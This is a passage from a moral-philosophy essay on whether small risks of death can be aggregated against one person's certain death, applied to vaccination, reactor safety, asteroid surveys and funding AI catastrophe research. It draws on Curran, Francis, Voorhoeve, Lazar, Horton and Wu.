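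A strict ex post theorist can resolve the conflict by forbidding the vaccine, and someone who aggregates can resolve it by letting the limps outweigh Bob's leg. Steuwer would save Bob's leg and let the wheel spin, though he thinks we should set contractualism aside if enough people would die. He doubts that the vaccine is special because everyone benefits from it in advance, since it would still seem permissible if it did nothing for a small group of people whom nobody could identify.

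### Should equal statistical losses count equally?

Guns raises a further problem for the ex post view, because applying it means comparing one certain death with a chance of several. The philosopher Victor Tadros considers a choice between killing exactly one person for certain and taking a 75 per cent chance of killing at least one and a 25 per cent chance of killing two. Both kill one person on average. Tadros prefers the second, because he thinks we have a special reason to avoid making a death certain.

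Steuwer objects that a death is just as bad for the person who dies whether or not someone else dies too. He proposes that we should treat two cases alike if they involve the same expected loss and differ only in how the possible losses are spread across outcomes, a principle he calls Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss. This principle implies that Wheel, Guns and Gas are equally hard to justify.

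An ex post theorist who discounts claims one by one cannot accept this. Suppose losing a leg is 70 per cent as bad as dying. Bob's claim of 0.7 is then weaker than the certain victim's claim in Wheel but stronger than the strongest competing claim in Guns, which is 0.63. In Gas, his claim is 28 million times as strong as anyone else's. To treat the cases alike, we would have to add up the Californians' claims, and in Gas these look much like the football viewers' claims, which we refused to add up against Jones.

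Steuwer considers whether a tiny chance of death might differ in kind from a few minutes of missed football. If so, we could add up the chances and still rescue Jones. But then someone who prefers the ex ante method could also add up the tiny chances and would no longer have to neglect the victim in Wheel, so the ex post view would lose one of its main attractions.

Rejecting the principle also has drawbacks. It gives the first death more weight than the second, and the second more than the third, although each is a whole life to the person who loses it. It also brings back the neglect of statistical lives that led people to the ex post view, since the view protects the unnamed person who will die in Wheel but not the life lost on average in Gas.

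Curran rejects the principle anyway. She thinks an average number of deaths matters only as a guide to what we can reasonably expect to happen, and in Gas we can reasonably expect nobody to die. Her position is consistent, and it fits her view that we should be able to explain our choice to the person who loses out. But at the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, removing a 1-in-40-million risk of death is worth 34 cents to each Californian. If Bob faced a bad headache instead of losing a leg, and would pay a dollar to avoid it, a strict opponent of aggregation would have to release the gas.

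## What if either everyone is saved or no one is?

The gas in Steuwer's last case would kill either all forty million Californians or none of them. Volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts, reactor accidents and AI catastrophes also endanger many people at once. We could justify vaccination and road safety to a dying patient because these measures will almost certainly save somebody. That justification doesn't extend to precautions against rare shared dangers, which will almost certainly save nobody.

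### The same pill against a shared danger

Curran shows the difference by changing one detail of Chancy Treatment, the choice between a pill for 100 million people and a cure for one patient. In the new version, Chancy Treatment (Dependent), each person's risk of the disease is still 0.005 per cent, but either all 100 million will develop it or none will.

Without the pill, the average number of deaths is still 5,000, but now there is a 99.995 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 0.005 per cent chance that all 100 million people do. Ranking people from worst off to best off no longer gives anyone a strong claim, because the first person on the list dies only if everybody does. Each of the 100 million has a claim of 0.00005, and the patient's claim is about 20,000 times as strong, just as it was ex ante.

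Someone who aggregates can ignore the change. As Curran points out in her 2022 paper, they can add up all the deaths in the catastrophe and then discount the total by its improbability. For the pill, that gives 5,000 expected deaths in both versions. An opponent of aggregation has to discount each death separately and cannot add them up.

Marina Moreno makes a similar point with smaller numbers in an article for Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022). In one case, a ship with 1,000 people aboard may sink, and we can lower the chance by 0.1 percentage points. In another, 1,000 people have a disease, and a medicine would lower each one's separate risk of dying by the same amount. Either way we save one person on average. But our chance of saving anyone is 0.1 per cent for the ship and 63 per cent for the disease. Moreno thinks this gives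 someone who rejects aggregation a reason to help the people with the disease.

Curran explains the difference by asking what we could say to those we leave to die. If AI endangered each citizen separately, Arthur could tell his ten patients that treating them would mean letting about fifty other people die. He can't say this about a shared danger, because he is almost certain that if he treats the patients, nobody else will die as a result.

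That is a fair description of what Arthur can expect. But real risks are often partly shared, and the view looks stranger in these cases. Suppose the 100 million people live in separate communities. Within each community, either everyone or no one will develop the disease, independently of the other communities. The table shows how the strongest ex post claim to the pill changes with community size.

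| People in each community | Number of communities | Strongest claim to the pill | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | Almost 1 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.993 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.39 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.049 | 5,000 |
| 100 million | 1 | 0.00005 | 5,000 |

Each person faces the same risk in every case. Someone in the single large community could reasonably ask why there should be so much less reason to protect her just because more people share her fate.

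A shared danger can cause this problem without killing everyone. Suppose a reactor accident would kill 300 of the 300,000 people living nearby. On the assumptions used earlier, a new safety requirement lowers the chance of such an accident by 1 in 20,000 a year. The first 300 people on the list then have claims of 1 in 20,000, which are a thousand times as strong as each neighbour's ex ante claim but still tiny. No ex post claim to a precaution can be stronger than the chance that the precaution will save somebody.

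### Counting many precautions together

This reasoning requires us to treat Donald and leave ten million people unprotected below the volcano. To avoid that conclusion, Curran first suggests that we judge a whole programme of precautions instead of each project separately. Any one project may be unlikely to save anybody, but natural disasters happen often enough that a large programme will probably save people.

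She illustrates this with two imaginary choices. In Lottery, you can either save one life or receive one of the N tickets in a lottery. If your ticket wins, you save 100,000 people. If N is 1,000, the ticket saves 100 people on average, but each of the 100,000 has a claim of only 0.001, so an ex post opponent of aggregation has to save the one. In Grand Lottery, you can either save X lives or receive one ticket in each of X lotteries. With enough tickets, you will almost certainly win at least once, and the people you save will have claims of nearly full strength.

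If each of n precautions has an independent chance p of saving somebody, the chance that they all save nobody is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one saves somebody is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table shows how many precautions we need for three levels of confidence that at least one will save somebody.

| Chance that one precaution saves anyone | For a 50% chance | For a 70% chance | For a 95% chance |
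|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 12 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 120 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 1,204 | 2,995 |
| 0.05% (the volcano project) | 1,386 | 2,408 | 5,990 |
| 0.00005% (Arthur's donation) | 1.4 million | 2.4 million | 6 million |

Curran is right that the chance of success rises as X gets closer to N. But someone who buys one ticket in each of several lotteries, and enters as many lotteries as there are tickets in each, has only a 63 per cent chance of winning at least once. Reaching 95 per cent takes about three times as many tickets.

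The number of patients who go untreated grows too. In Grand Lottery, choosing the 2,995 tickets means letting 2,995 patients die. If we treat a claim of 0.95 as equal to a certain one, we can still choose the tickets, because the 100,000 people we would probably save outnumber the patients.

Curran argues that supporters of catastrophe prevention can't use the same defence, because they would need an impractical number of projects. The last row of the table supports her. Arthur's donation also halves a one-in-a-million risk, so a second donation of the same size could at best remove the other half. To get a 95 per cent chance of saving anyone, we would have to make similar donations against millions of separate catastrophes. Curran adds that projects may share assumptions and models and so tend to fail together, which would raise the number further.

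But the same limit applies to natural disasters. However many flood defences a town builds, they can't save anyone unless the river floods. A programme can therefore be almost certain to save people only if at least one of the disasters it guards against is almost certain to happen. There are roughly 1,350 potentially active volcanoes, and few stand above a city of ten million people, so we could never carry out 5,990 projects like the one in Natural Disaster. The programme would have to include more common disasters, such as floods and storms, and most of our confidence that it would save somebody would come from those.

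### A programme with a 70 per cent chance

Curran admits two problems with this defence. One is that many worthwhile programmes aren't almost certain to save anyone. She imagines a disaster-prevention programme with a 70 per cent chance of saving lives, and thinks we shouldn't rule it out. But the people it might save have claims of only 0.7, clearly weaker than that of a patient who will certainly die without treatment. Under pairwise comparison the patient wins, even if the programme would probably save 100,000 people.

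She suggests two responses. We could accept that the defence covers only programmes that are nearly certain to work, since those are the ones it would be most counterintuitive to forbid. Or we could let the claims of 0.7 add up against the patient's claim because they are nearly as strong. Together, 100,000 such claims would easily outweigh those of the 1,204 patients we could have treated instead of taking 1,204 precautions. But that is partial aggregation, so someone who accepts the strict ban can't use it.

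Accepting the limit has an odd consequence. Suppose we treat a claim of 0.95 as equal to a certain one, and nothing weaker. A government that can afford 1,204 precautions, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of saving anyone, must spend the money on patients instead. If it could afford 2,995, it could fund them all, because their combined chance of saving someone would reach 0.95. If it then had to cancel one, it would have to abandon the rest. Moving the threshold only changes the number at which this happens.

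### Adding a useless measure

The other problem is that a good programme can justify measures that contribute nothing to it. Curran asks us to imagine adding one more measure to a programme that will almost certainly save lives. The enlarged programme is also justified, as long as the addition neither endangers the people the programme would save nor leaves at least as many other people with equally strong claims. The extra measure can therefore "piggyback" on the others.

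This is awkward for a critic of AI catastrophe prevention. Suppose a government's flood defences will almost certainly save 100,000 people, and someone proposes adding Arthur's donation to the budget, which would leave ten patients untreated. The enlarged programme would still almost certainly save 100,000 people, who greatly outnumber the ten patients, so it would pass even if the government spent the donation on a statue.

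Comparing the programme with and without each measure would rule out the donation, but it would also rule out good measures. If we remove the donation, we can treat ten more patients, and no flood victim is any worse off. But in the programme of 2,995 precautions, if each precaution costs as much as treating one patient, cancelling one saves a patient for certain. It lowers the programme's chance of saving anyone by only 0.005 percentage points, and gives the people it protected a 0.1 per cent greater chance of dying. The patient has by far the strongest claim, so by this test we should cancel the precaution.

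The same is true of the next precaution, and the one after that. If we continue, we end up with no precautions and 2,995 treated patients. But we agreed at the start that the full programme was better than this. A strict ex post theorist who uses both tests therefore has circular preferences. For example, an official who reviewed the budget one item at a time would cut every precaution, even though she would vote against abolishing the whole programme at once.

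Curran notes that ex post reasoning can judge a group of actions differently from the individual actions in it. Philosophers usually count this against the ex post method, but she relies on it to protect the city. We could avoid the circle by ranking the measures by how many lives each saves on average for its cost, and cutting the least effective ones. A sensible government would probably choose this way, but doing so requires adding up small chances, which the ban forbids.

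Suppose we had to explain the volcano project to Donald. We would tell him that he has to die because the programme as a whole will save people from floods in other towns. He could reply that we can build the flood defences, skip the volcano project and still pay for his treatment. It is hard to see how a contractualist could answer him without mentioning the number of people living below the volcano.

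### Who decides what belongs to the programme?

In Steuwer's groundwater example, whether the authorities could use a dangerous chemical depended on whether the state or its counties decided. Programmes of precautions have a similar problem. Suppose a country is considering 3,000 precautions, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of saving anyone. If the national government decides on all of them together, the programme has a 95 per cent chance of saving somebody. If 100 districts each decide on thirty, each district's programme has only a 3 per cent chance. Every district would then have to spend the money on patients, although the dangers, the costs and the people are the same.

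If a programme includes whatever one authority decides on at one time, a five-year plan could justify precautions that five annual budgets could not. It would also be unclear how to treat private donors. Arthur's donation is a single ticket when judged alone, but it is also part of what thousands of donors do to prevent disasters.

Grouping precautions by the danger they address seems more natural. Measures against flooding often use the same equipment and expertise, and they have little in common with AI research. Arthur's donation could then no longer be justified by grouping it with the flood defences. But the volcano project could be grouped only with other volcano projects, and asteroid surveys would have to be justified on their own.

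A critic might reply that floods, volcanoes and asteroids should be grouped together as natural disasters, which would exempt the asteroid survey from the objection. But we could equally group AI catastrophes with explosions at chemical plants and other industrial accidents, which are common enough that a programme against them will almost certainly save someone. The critic needs a reason, independent of the conclusion they want, for using a broad category in one case and a narrow one in the other.

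Some opponents of aggregation can't use the programme defence. Frick's decomposition test requires us to justify each action to each person when we perform it, and we can't justify the volcano project to Donald that way. Anyone who relies on the test to rule out forced medical experiments would need to explain why it doesn't also rule out the volcano project.

### Precautions that work but may never be needed

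Curran's second reply avoids these difficulties because it applies to individual precautions. She points out that a precaution can have a low chance of saving anyone for different reasons. Earthquake-resistant buildings reliably save lives in an earthquake, and a good evacuation plan reduces deaths when a volcano erupts. Their chance of saving anyone soon is low only because the disaster may not happen. In her view, efforts to shape the far future have a low chance of success because we can't reliably control what happens then, however likely a catastrophe is.

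In her 2025 article, Curran uses this point to answer the objection that some of the dangers that concern longtermists may be quite likely, whereas the AI catastrophe in Arthur's case is very unlikely. She replies that the likelihood of a danger makes little difference if we can lower it by only a tiny amount. She allows some exceptions, such as leaving money in trust for future people, which may have a high chance of benefiting them.

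It isn't obvious that the reason for the low chance should affect anyone's claim. Suppose one city has a 0.1 per cent chance of an eruption and an evacuation plan that is certain to work. Another city is certain to have an eruption, but its plan has only a 0.1 per cent chance of working. If an eruption would otherwise kill everyone, each plan raises every resident's chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points, so their claims are equally strong. If anything, people certain to face an eruption seem to need help more. Curran herself accepts that we might give extra weight to the claims of future people who face a large danger, because they can expect to be so badly off.

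According to Curran, the difference matters over a longer period. If the chance of an eruption is 0.1 per cent each year and the city maintains its plan, the chance that the plan will save people keeps growing, reaching 50 per cent after 693 years and 95 per cent after 2,995. Waiting doesn't help the city whose plan will probably fail, because once its volcano has erupted, the plan has either worked or failed.

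But this reply misclassifies Arthur's donation. In the example, his money halves the danger, which makes the research extremely effective. It will probably save nobody only because the catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, so the donation resembles the reliable evacuation plan. Curran could change the example so that the research removes one in two million from a 10 per cent danger. Each citizen's claim would stay the same, and the example would then fit her description. Whether real AI safety work fits it depends on the work itself.

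### How far ahead can we look?

Looking further ahead is reasonable up to a point. When a city requires stronger buildings, it expects them to stand for decades, so it would be silly to judge them by their first year. The natural period to consider is the time the precaution will last.

Curran doesn't say what period the volcano's 0.05 per cent chance of erupting covers. If it is the chance each year and the engineering project lasts a century, the project has a 4.9 per cent chance of saving the city. Donald's claim is still about twenty times as strong as any resident's. The project would have to last almost 6,000 years to have a 95 per cent chance of saving the city.

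A government could rebuild the project every century, but then it would have to pay for it sixty times, and each time the money could instead save another patient like Donald. This has the same problem as Grand Lottery, with the tickets spread over time. At each rebuilding, that century's patient would have a much stronger claim to be saved than any resident would have to protection for the next hundred years.

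Very long periods also make the prediction less reliable. Within 6,000 years, people might abandon the city or invent a much better way to protect it. People don't ordinarily defend an evacuation plan by saying that the volcano will probably erupt within the next 3,000 years.

If we ignored these limits, we could justify almost any precaution against a recurring danger. Curran accepts that, on her account, contractualism can favour long-term projects that reliably prevent harms which are very likely to happen eventually. She calls this "a peculiar result". But if research permanently lowered the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe, the chance that it would save someone would also grow over time.

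### Earthquakes, reactors and asteroids

We can test both replies on four kinds of disaster, over each precaution's working life if it has one, and over a century for asteroids. Suppose a city has a 1 per cent yearly chance of an earthquake that would kill people in ordinary buildings but not in strengthened ones, and that the buildings last 70 years. Suppose also that a reactor plant runs for 60 years and that, as before, the new requirement halves its yearly chance of a large release.

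Estimates of the chance of human extinction are much more speculative. In the same issue of Intergenerational Justice Review, Johannes Kattan lists Toby Ord's estimates of one in a million for asteroids and about 1 in 10 for AI over the next hundred years. Both include catastrophes that would permanently destroy humanity's potential without killing everyone, so the chance of extinction may be lower. The table uses the asteroid figure, generously assumes that we could find and deflect every dangerous asteroid, and includes Arthur's donation for comparison.

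| Precaution | Period | Chance that it saves anyone | Years needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger buildings in one city | 70 years | 51% | 300 |
| Stronger buildings in ten cities | 70 years | 99.9% | 30 |
| Safety requirement at one reactor | 60 years | 0.3% | 60,000 |
| Safety requirement at 400 reactors | 60 years | 70% | 150 |
| Surveys for city-sized asteroids | 100 years | At most 0.4% | At least 72,000 |
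| Complete protection from extinction-sized asteroids | 100 years | 0.0001% | 300 million |
| Arthur's donation | 71 years | 0.00005% | 425 million |

The earthquake rules pass, but only with both replies. Over 70 years, the rules have about an even chance of benefiting a single city, which isn't enough to outweigh saving a patient who would otherwise certainly die. A building code that covers ten such cities, far enough apart that their earthquakes are independent, will almost certainly save somebody. Treating the ten cities as one programme isn't suspicious either, because countries commonly adopt building codes as a single policy and the rules address a single danger.

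The reactor requirement is a borderline case. At one plant, it is very unlikely to save anyone. If every country adopted it, it would cover a little over 400 reactors and have about a 70 per cent chance of preventing at least one large release. That is the same chance as in Curran's example of a worthwhile programme that a strict opponent of aggregation can't justify. The United States has 94 reactors, so its regulator, acting alone, would have only about a 25 per cent chance of preventing at least one large release. On this view, a national regulator has less reason than an international one to adopt the same rule.

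Surveys for city-sized asteroids fail the test. Deflecting an asteroid of this size looks feasible, so the surveys, like earthquake-resistant buildings, would probably help if we needed them. But such impacts are so rare that a survey that finds about half of the asteroids has at most a 0.4 per cent chance of saving anyone in a century, and the true chance is lower because many of these asteroids would fall in the ocean or on empty land. We also can't combine the surveys with similar projects elsewhere, as we can with buildings, because one survey already protects the whole planet. They would pass only as part of a broader programme against natural disasters, and nearly all of that programme's chance of saving anyone would come from protection against floods and earthquakes.

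Protection from asteroids large enough to cause human extinction fails by a much larger margin. It would still fail if we added every other natural threat to humanity's survival, because Ord estimates the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century.

On Ord's figures, a programme that removed only one hundredth of the 1-in-10 danger of an AI catastrophe would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, a thousand times the chance for complete asteroid protection. Moreno allows that someone who rejects aggregation might support work against a shared danger if it reduced the danger by enough. But on the strict version of that view, even if we removed nine tenths of a 1-in-10 danger, each person's claim would be only 0.09, and a single patient facing certain death would still come first.

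Someone who accepts all of this could still favour earthquake rules over AI research because the rules will almost certainly save somebody, but they would then have to reject asteroid detection too. Over a lifetime, complete protection from extinction-sized asteroids has about a 1-in-1.4-million chance of saving anyone, and Arthur's donation has a 1-in-2-million chance. If Arthur's chance is too small to justify leaving a patient untreated, the chance from asteroid protection is too small as well.

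## Would adding up some claims but not others solve the problem?

Partial aggregation lets weaker claims add up against a stronger one if they are close enough to it in strength. This could give a critic of catastrophe prevention a cutoff that a strict ban on adding up claims doesn't provide. The critic could accept ordinary safety policies and reject AI research if the claims to the policies were strong enough to count against a dying patient's claim and the claims to the research were too weak.

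### How much may we favour ourselves?

*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) proposes a version of this approach called Aggregate Relevant Claims. We first discard any claim that is much weaker than the strongest claim on the other side. We then add up the remaining claims, giving more weight to the stronger ones, and choose the option with the greater total.

Voorhoeve decides which claims are too weak by asking how far people may favour themselves. Suppose you are about to become paraplegic, a stranger is about to die, and you can pay for only one cure. Curing the stranger would be admirable, but you may cure yourself. A claim to be saved from paraplegia is therefore relevant to a claim to be saved from death, and enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh one death. If you were only about to get a headache, you would have to save the stranger. The same is true of everyone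 else facing a headache, so no number of headaches can outweigh the death.

Many people seem to agree that some claims can be added up and others can't. *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophers and philosophy students. About 64 per cent thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that no number of headaches could. Another 31 per cent would always save the life, and 4 per cent thought that enough cases of either could outweigh it. The sample probably included too many people who already cared about the question.

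This account would justify Curran's disaster programme, which has a 70 per cent chance of saving 100,000 people. Nobody has to give up a 70 per cent chance of survival so that a stranger can live for certain, so claims of that strength are relevant and may add up against the patients' claims, as Curran suggested.

But a claim of 0.7 is an easy case. Voorhoeve limits his account to choices whose results we know for certain, so we need a way to extend it to the much smaller chances involved in most disaster prevention.

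### Crossing the road to help a choking child

Curran extends it with what she calls the Sacrifice Test. A weaker claim is relevant to a stronger one only if the person with the weaker claim could permissibly avoid the smaller harm instead of saving someone else from the greater one.

She applies the test to a case called Risky Rescue. Harry is out for a walk when he sees a child choking on a sweet across the road. Nobody else can help, and the child will probably suffocate if he does nothing. He can't see any traffic, but the road is fairly dangerous and visibility is poor, so there is a very small risk that a vehicle will appear and kill him. Most people would agree that Harry must cross.

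Curran concludes that a tiny risk of death is to a large one what a headache is to death. Each citizen in Arthur's case faces a tiny risk, so on her view their claims don't count against those of his ten patients. She thinks measuring claims ex post makes no difference, because it would be wrong to let someone die to avoid a five-in-ten-million chance of dying yourself. She also argues that nobody will experience the sum of 100 million tiny changes in prospects, just as nobody on the late train suffers all the delays.

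Under this test, the cutoff is the greatest risk of death that we must run to save a stranger. There is no agreed figure, but some cases are fairly clear. Arthur's donation removes a 1-in-2-million risk for each citizen, about what someone in Massachusetts faces on the roads in three or four days. We would surely have to accept that risk to save a life. Measles vaccination removes a risk of about 1 in 70 for a child in India, which is more than most people think we must accept. The volcano project removes a 1-in-2,000 risk, about the same as ten years on those roads, and it is hard to say whether we would have to accept that.

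But Risky Rescue may not show that tiny risks are irrelevant. Harry would have to cross the road whether his claim counted for nothing or was outweighed by the child's much stronger claim. To tell these explanations apart, we need a case with more people. Suppose we could save the child only if a million people each crossed a road with a 1-in-100,000 chance of being killed. On average ten of them would die, and few of us would think they all had to cross. If each of them instead had to put up with a headache to save the child, an opponent of aggregation would say that they should. So small risks of death seem to add up in a way that headaches don't.

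Curran could reply that this is because we can expect about ten people to die. Suppose instead that the million people share a single 1-in-100,000 danger that would kill all of them or none. If they help, the child will live and almost certainly nobody will die. Some people will think the million must help, and others will refuse to risk a million lives to save one. Our intuitions are less certain here than in Harry's case, and this is the case that resembles Arthur's.

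### Discounting before or after judging relevance

Curran discounts a claim for improbability before she asks whether it is relevant. We could instead judge relevance by how bad the harm would be if it happened, and discount the claim only when we add it to others. Then a claim to avoid any risk of death, however small, would be relevant to a claim to avoid certain death, because the harm is the same.

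Curran considers this alternative in a footnote and rejects it because it would ban the flights over the remote island in her example. The islander's undiscounted claim would make the passengers' claims irrelevant, and discounting it afterwards wouldn't make them relevant again.

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, offers a way around this problem by separating three things that we usually measure together as the strength of a claim: how well it can stay relevant against stronger claims, how well it can make weaker claims irrelevant, and how much it adds to the total. Francis measures the first by the worst harm the person might suffer, and the other two by the expected loss, which shrinks as the harm becomes less likely. The islander's claim is then too weak to exclude the passengers' claims, but it still counts against any other claim, even a claim to be saved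 from certain death.

In Francis's main example, we can either save 100 Texans from certain death or remove a 1-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die. If we discount first, the New Yorkers' claims are probably irrelevant and we save the Texans. If we judge the harm first, we add up all the claims and save the New Yorkers, because 800 expected deaths outweigh 100.

Francis defends this answer by changing the example. We can now either save one Californian, Ted, or stop a random lottery that will kill exactly 800 of the eight million New Yorkers. Surely we should save the 800. If we measure claims ex ante, each New Yorker's claim, which is based on a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, must then be relevant to Ted's. Francis then argues that a claim's relevance can't depend on how many other people we would help, because we are supposed to consider each person separately. So the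 New Yorkers' claims should stay relevant when they will all live or die together.

An opponent could measure claims ex post and say that we save the 800 because those people would certainly die, not because tiny risks are relevant. Francis replies with another pair of lotteries:

- In one, 99 million people each hold one of 100 million tickets, and the holder of the winning ticket will die. We can stop the lottery or save 99 million other people from a broken finger. Ex post, there is a 99 per cent chance that someone will die, so the broken fingers are irrelevant.
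- In the other, only Bill holds a ticket. His risk is so small that the broken fingers must be relevant. We impose larger risks on pedestrians when we drive someone with a broken finger to hospital.

So on the ex post view, whether a broken finger counts depends on how many people hold tickets, even though none of them faces a greater risk than Bill. Someone could consistently accept this, but it would then be harder for them to object that adding up headaches fails to treat people as separate individuals.

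Francis's own view also has an unattractive result. If there are enough Texans, it implies that we should let one random Californian die rather than let everyone in Texas get a migraine. This is because each Californian's risk of death is too small to make a migraine irrelevant.

Francis defends this with the example of in-flight entertainment systems. Air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015, and these systems make up between 0.003 and 0.01 per cent of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, producing them kills between 100 and 330 people a year. It isn't obvious that we should stop making them, but stopping would seem much more clearly right if the factories leaked a chemical that killed several known people with a rare allergy. This is a fair point about how people react, but it means Francis's view protects Jones from the football viewers only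 because we know he is the one in pain.

The table shows whose claims would count against a dying patient's, using lifetime figures except for the volcano, whose period Curran doesn't specify.

| Policy | Discounting first, ex ante | Discounting first, ex post | Judging the harm first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measles vaccination in India | Yes (1 in 70) | Yes (almost 1) | Yes |
| 5% more measles vaccination in the US | Probably not (1 in 47,000) | Yes (almost 1) | Yes |
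| Volcano project | Unclear (1 in 2,000) | Unclear (1 in 2,000) | Yes |
| Surveys for city-sized asteroids | No (1 in 2.7 million) | Unclear (at most 1 in 340) | Yes |
| Complete protection from extinction-sized asteroids | No (1 in 1.4 million) | No (1 in 1.4 million) | Yes |
| Arthur's donation | No (1 in 2 million) | No (1 in 2 million) | Yes |

A claim that counts can still be outweighed by others. If we judge the harm first, Arthur should fund the research because it saves 50 people on average, while the treatment saves ten. On the generous assumptions used earlier, the surveys for city-sized asteroids save about 42 lives a year on average, so they would be justified if the same money could treat fewer than 42 patients a year.

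### A corridor with a million buttons

Even if we could agree on which claims are relevant, partial aggregation would face a problem with repeated choices. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, points out that it seems wrong to cure many headaches instead of saving a life, but acceptable to cure someone's headache in a way that exposes them to a tiny risk of death. He argues that these judgements are inconsistent, because if we take the tiny risk often enough, someone will probably die. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses risk to argue that no partially aggregative view can be adequate.

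In a small version of his argument, you have to walk down a corridor with a million buttons. Each button you press cures one person's headache and gives somebody else one of a million lottery tickets. After you reach the end, a machine draws one of the million tickets and kills whoever holds it, if anyone does.

Each of a million buttons cures one headache and exposes someone to a one-in-a-million risk of death. Pressing any one of them seems permissible, whatever you have already pressed, just as we may risk a fatal accident by driving to the shop to buy someone aspirin. But if you press them all, you will cure a million headaches and certainly kill one person. Partial aggregationists think you may never kill someone to cure headaches, however many, so choices that each seem permissible lead to a result their view rules out. It is also hard to say where you should have stopped. After 100,000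 buttons, the chance of a death is 10 per cent, and the next button raises it by only one in a million.

In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu replies that Horton relies on questionable principles about sequences of choices. Horton's argument assumes that pressing a button in the corridor is morally like pressing it on its own. It also assumes that a sequence is permissible if each choice in it is, and that if a sequence is permissible, we could permissibly choose its final outcome all at once. Wu shows that these assumptions cause trouble for partial aggregation even when there is no risk.

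In his example, you must choose whom to save on three separate days. Suppose that 20 arms outweigh one life and 20 fingers outweigh one arm, but no number of fingers outweighs a life.

| Day | One group | The other group | Whom you should save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 arms | The 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms | 1,600 fingers | The 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life | The 1 life |

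Choosing correctly each day saves one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers, while choosing wrongly each day saves twice as many of each. Given a single choice between these totals, you should obviously take the larger one.

Wu thinks we should reject Horton's assumptions about sequences, because they also conflict with judgements that have nothing to do with aggregation. Suppose a machine gives you electric shocks, and each time you turn it up by one notch, the pain barely increases and you receive $10,000. It may make sense to accept each turn, but not to choose a plan of 1,000 turns that leaves you in agony with $10 million. Wu argues that we can judge choices one at a time or as a whole plan, but that Horton's assumptions require us to do both.

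This keeps partial aggregation from contradicting itself, but both options have drawbacks. Judging one choice at a time means saving half as many people as you could have. Horton objects that it would be absurd to require those three choices but forbid someone to produce their combined result in a single choice. Judging the whole plan means that whom you should save on Monday may depend on whether your weak heart will last until Wednesday. A government's choice could similarly depend on whether it expected to win the next election.

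Wu's reply also makes it harder to combine partial aggregation with the programme defence. If we judge choices one at a time, it is permissible to drive to the shop, but we can't justify the volcano project as part of a programme that will probably save somebody. If we judge whole plans, we can use the programme defence, but we must also add up all the trips to the shop, which together will kill someone for the sake of small conveniences. Wu suggests that the right perspective may vary from case to case, but someone who wants to permit both the driving and the volcano project needs a reason to judge the trips one at a time and the project as part of a whole plan.

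Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, accepts that the way we group choices matters and discusses a separate dilemma that Horton posed in 2018. Suppose a hospital should save five people from each losing a limb instead of saving one person from death. In another choice, it should save 1,000 fingers instead of preventing 100 cases of paraplegia. If the two choices are combined, so that the hospital must either save the limbs and fingers or prevent the death and paraplegia, it should prevent the death and paraplegia. Hart argues that every partially aggregative view has reversals of this kind, but that they aren't devastating, because one claim can affect whether another is relevant. Even so, they imply that a health ministry can merge two correct budgets and get an incorrect one.

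### How many deaths must one person give way to?

Another response to Horton's corridor is to let people press all the buttons. Francis takes this view, as does Lazar in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*. They would still save a known person from certain death rather than cure any number of headaches. But if the victim is a random person among a million, each of whom faces only a tiny risk, they think curing enough headaches could justify the death. Horton finds it bizarre to give known lives, but not statistical ones, absolute priority over headaches.

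Lazar starts from our duties to rescue people, as Voorhoeve does, but he doesn't only compare one person with another. He asks how much risk one person would have to bear to prevent a certain number of expected deaths. Suppose we can either save Xavier from a 50 per cent risk of death or save ten million other people from a one-in-a-million risk each. Protecting Xavier saves half a life on average, while protecting the others saves ten lives.

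Lazar considers two proposals for when Xavier's claim should give way. On the first, Xavier keeps his claim until the number of expected deaths on the other side is so large that he would have to accept a 50 per cent risk of dying to prevent them. Lazar isn't sure whether that number is 10, 100 or 1,000. If it were 100, we could save half a life on average instead of 99, which he thinks is too wasteful. On the second, which he prefers, Xavier's claim gives way as soon as the expected deaths on the other side outweigh it, so we should protect the ten million. Both proposals multiply each possible death by its probability and add up the results, so it doesn't matter whether the ten million people would die separately or together.

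Lazar's preferred proposal, like Francis's view, would have Arthur fund the research. Lazar's first proposal comes closer to what a critic of catastrophe prevention wants. Suppose people must give up their own lives to prevent at least 1,000 expected deaths, but not fewer. The volcano project saves 5,000 people on average, so Donald loses his claim and the government may protect the city. Arthur's donation saves only 50 on average, so each of his ten patients keeps their claim and Arthur must treat them.

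This cutoff is principled because it depends on how much morality can ask of one person, but it doesn't separate ordinary policies from AI catastrophe prevention. A road programme that saves 100 people on average would fail if the money could instead save one dying patient. Arthur's donation would pass if it protected more people. If it lowered the risk of death by the same 1 in 2 million for all 8.1 billion people, it would save about 4,050 people on average.

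Curran's method of discounting first gives a different cutoff, based on the chance of death that a policy removes. The critic would have to set it low enough to include the volcano project, which removes a 1 in 2,000 chance. But on Toby Ord's figures, a programme that removed one hundredth of the danger from AI would lower each person's risk of death by nearly 1 in 1,000, if most of that danger is that everyone dies. Any cutoff that included the volcano project would then include this programme too, while still excluding complete protection from extinction-sized asteroids.

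## Can duties of government or other moral reasons support the policies instead?

Partial aggregation justifies some safety policies by letting small claims add up. Someone who wants to keep the strict ban on adding them up can look for a different justification. Safety rules protect people from dangers that somebody else creates, as when a nuclear plant endangers its neighbours or a driver endangers pedestrians, whereas a dying patient usually needs help with a danger that nobody created. If these are different kinds of claim, the patient's claim may not compete with the neighbours' at all, however much stronger it is.

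### A driver with bad brakes

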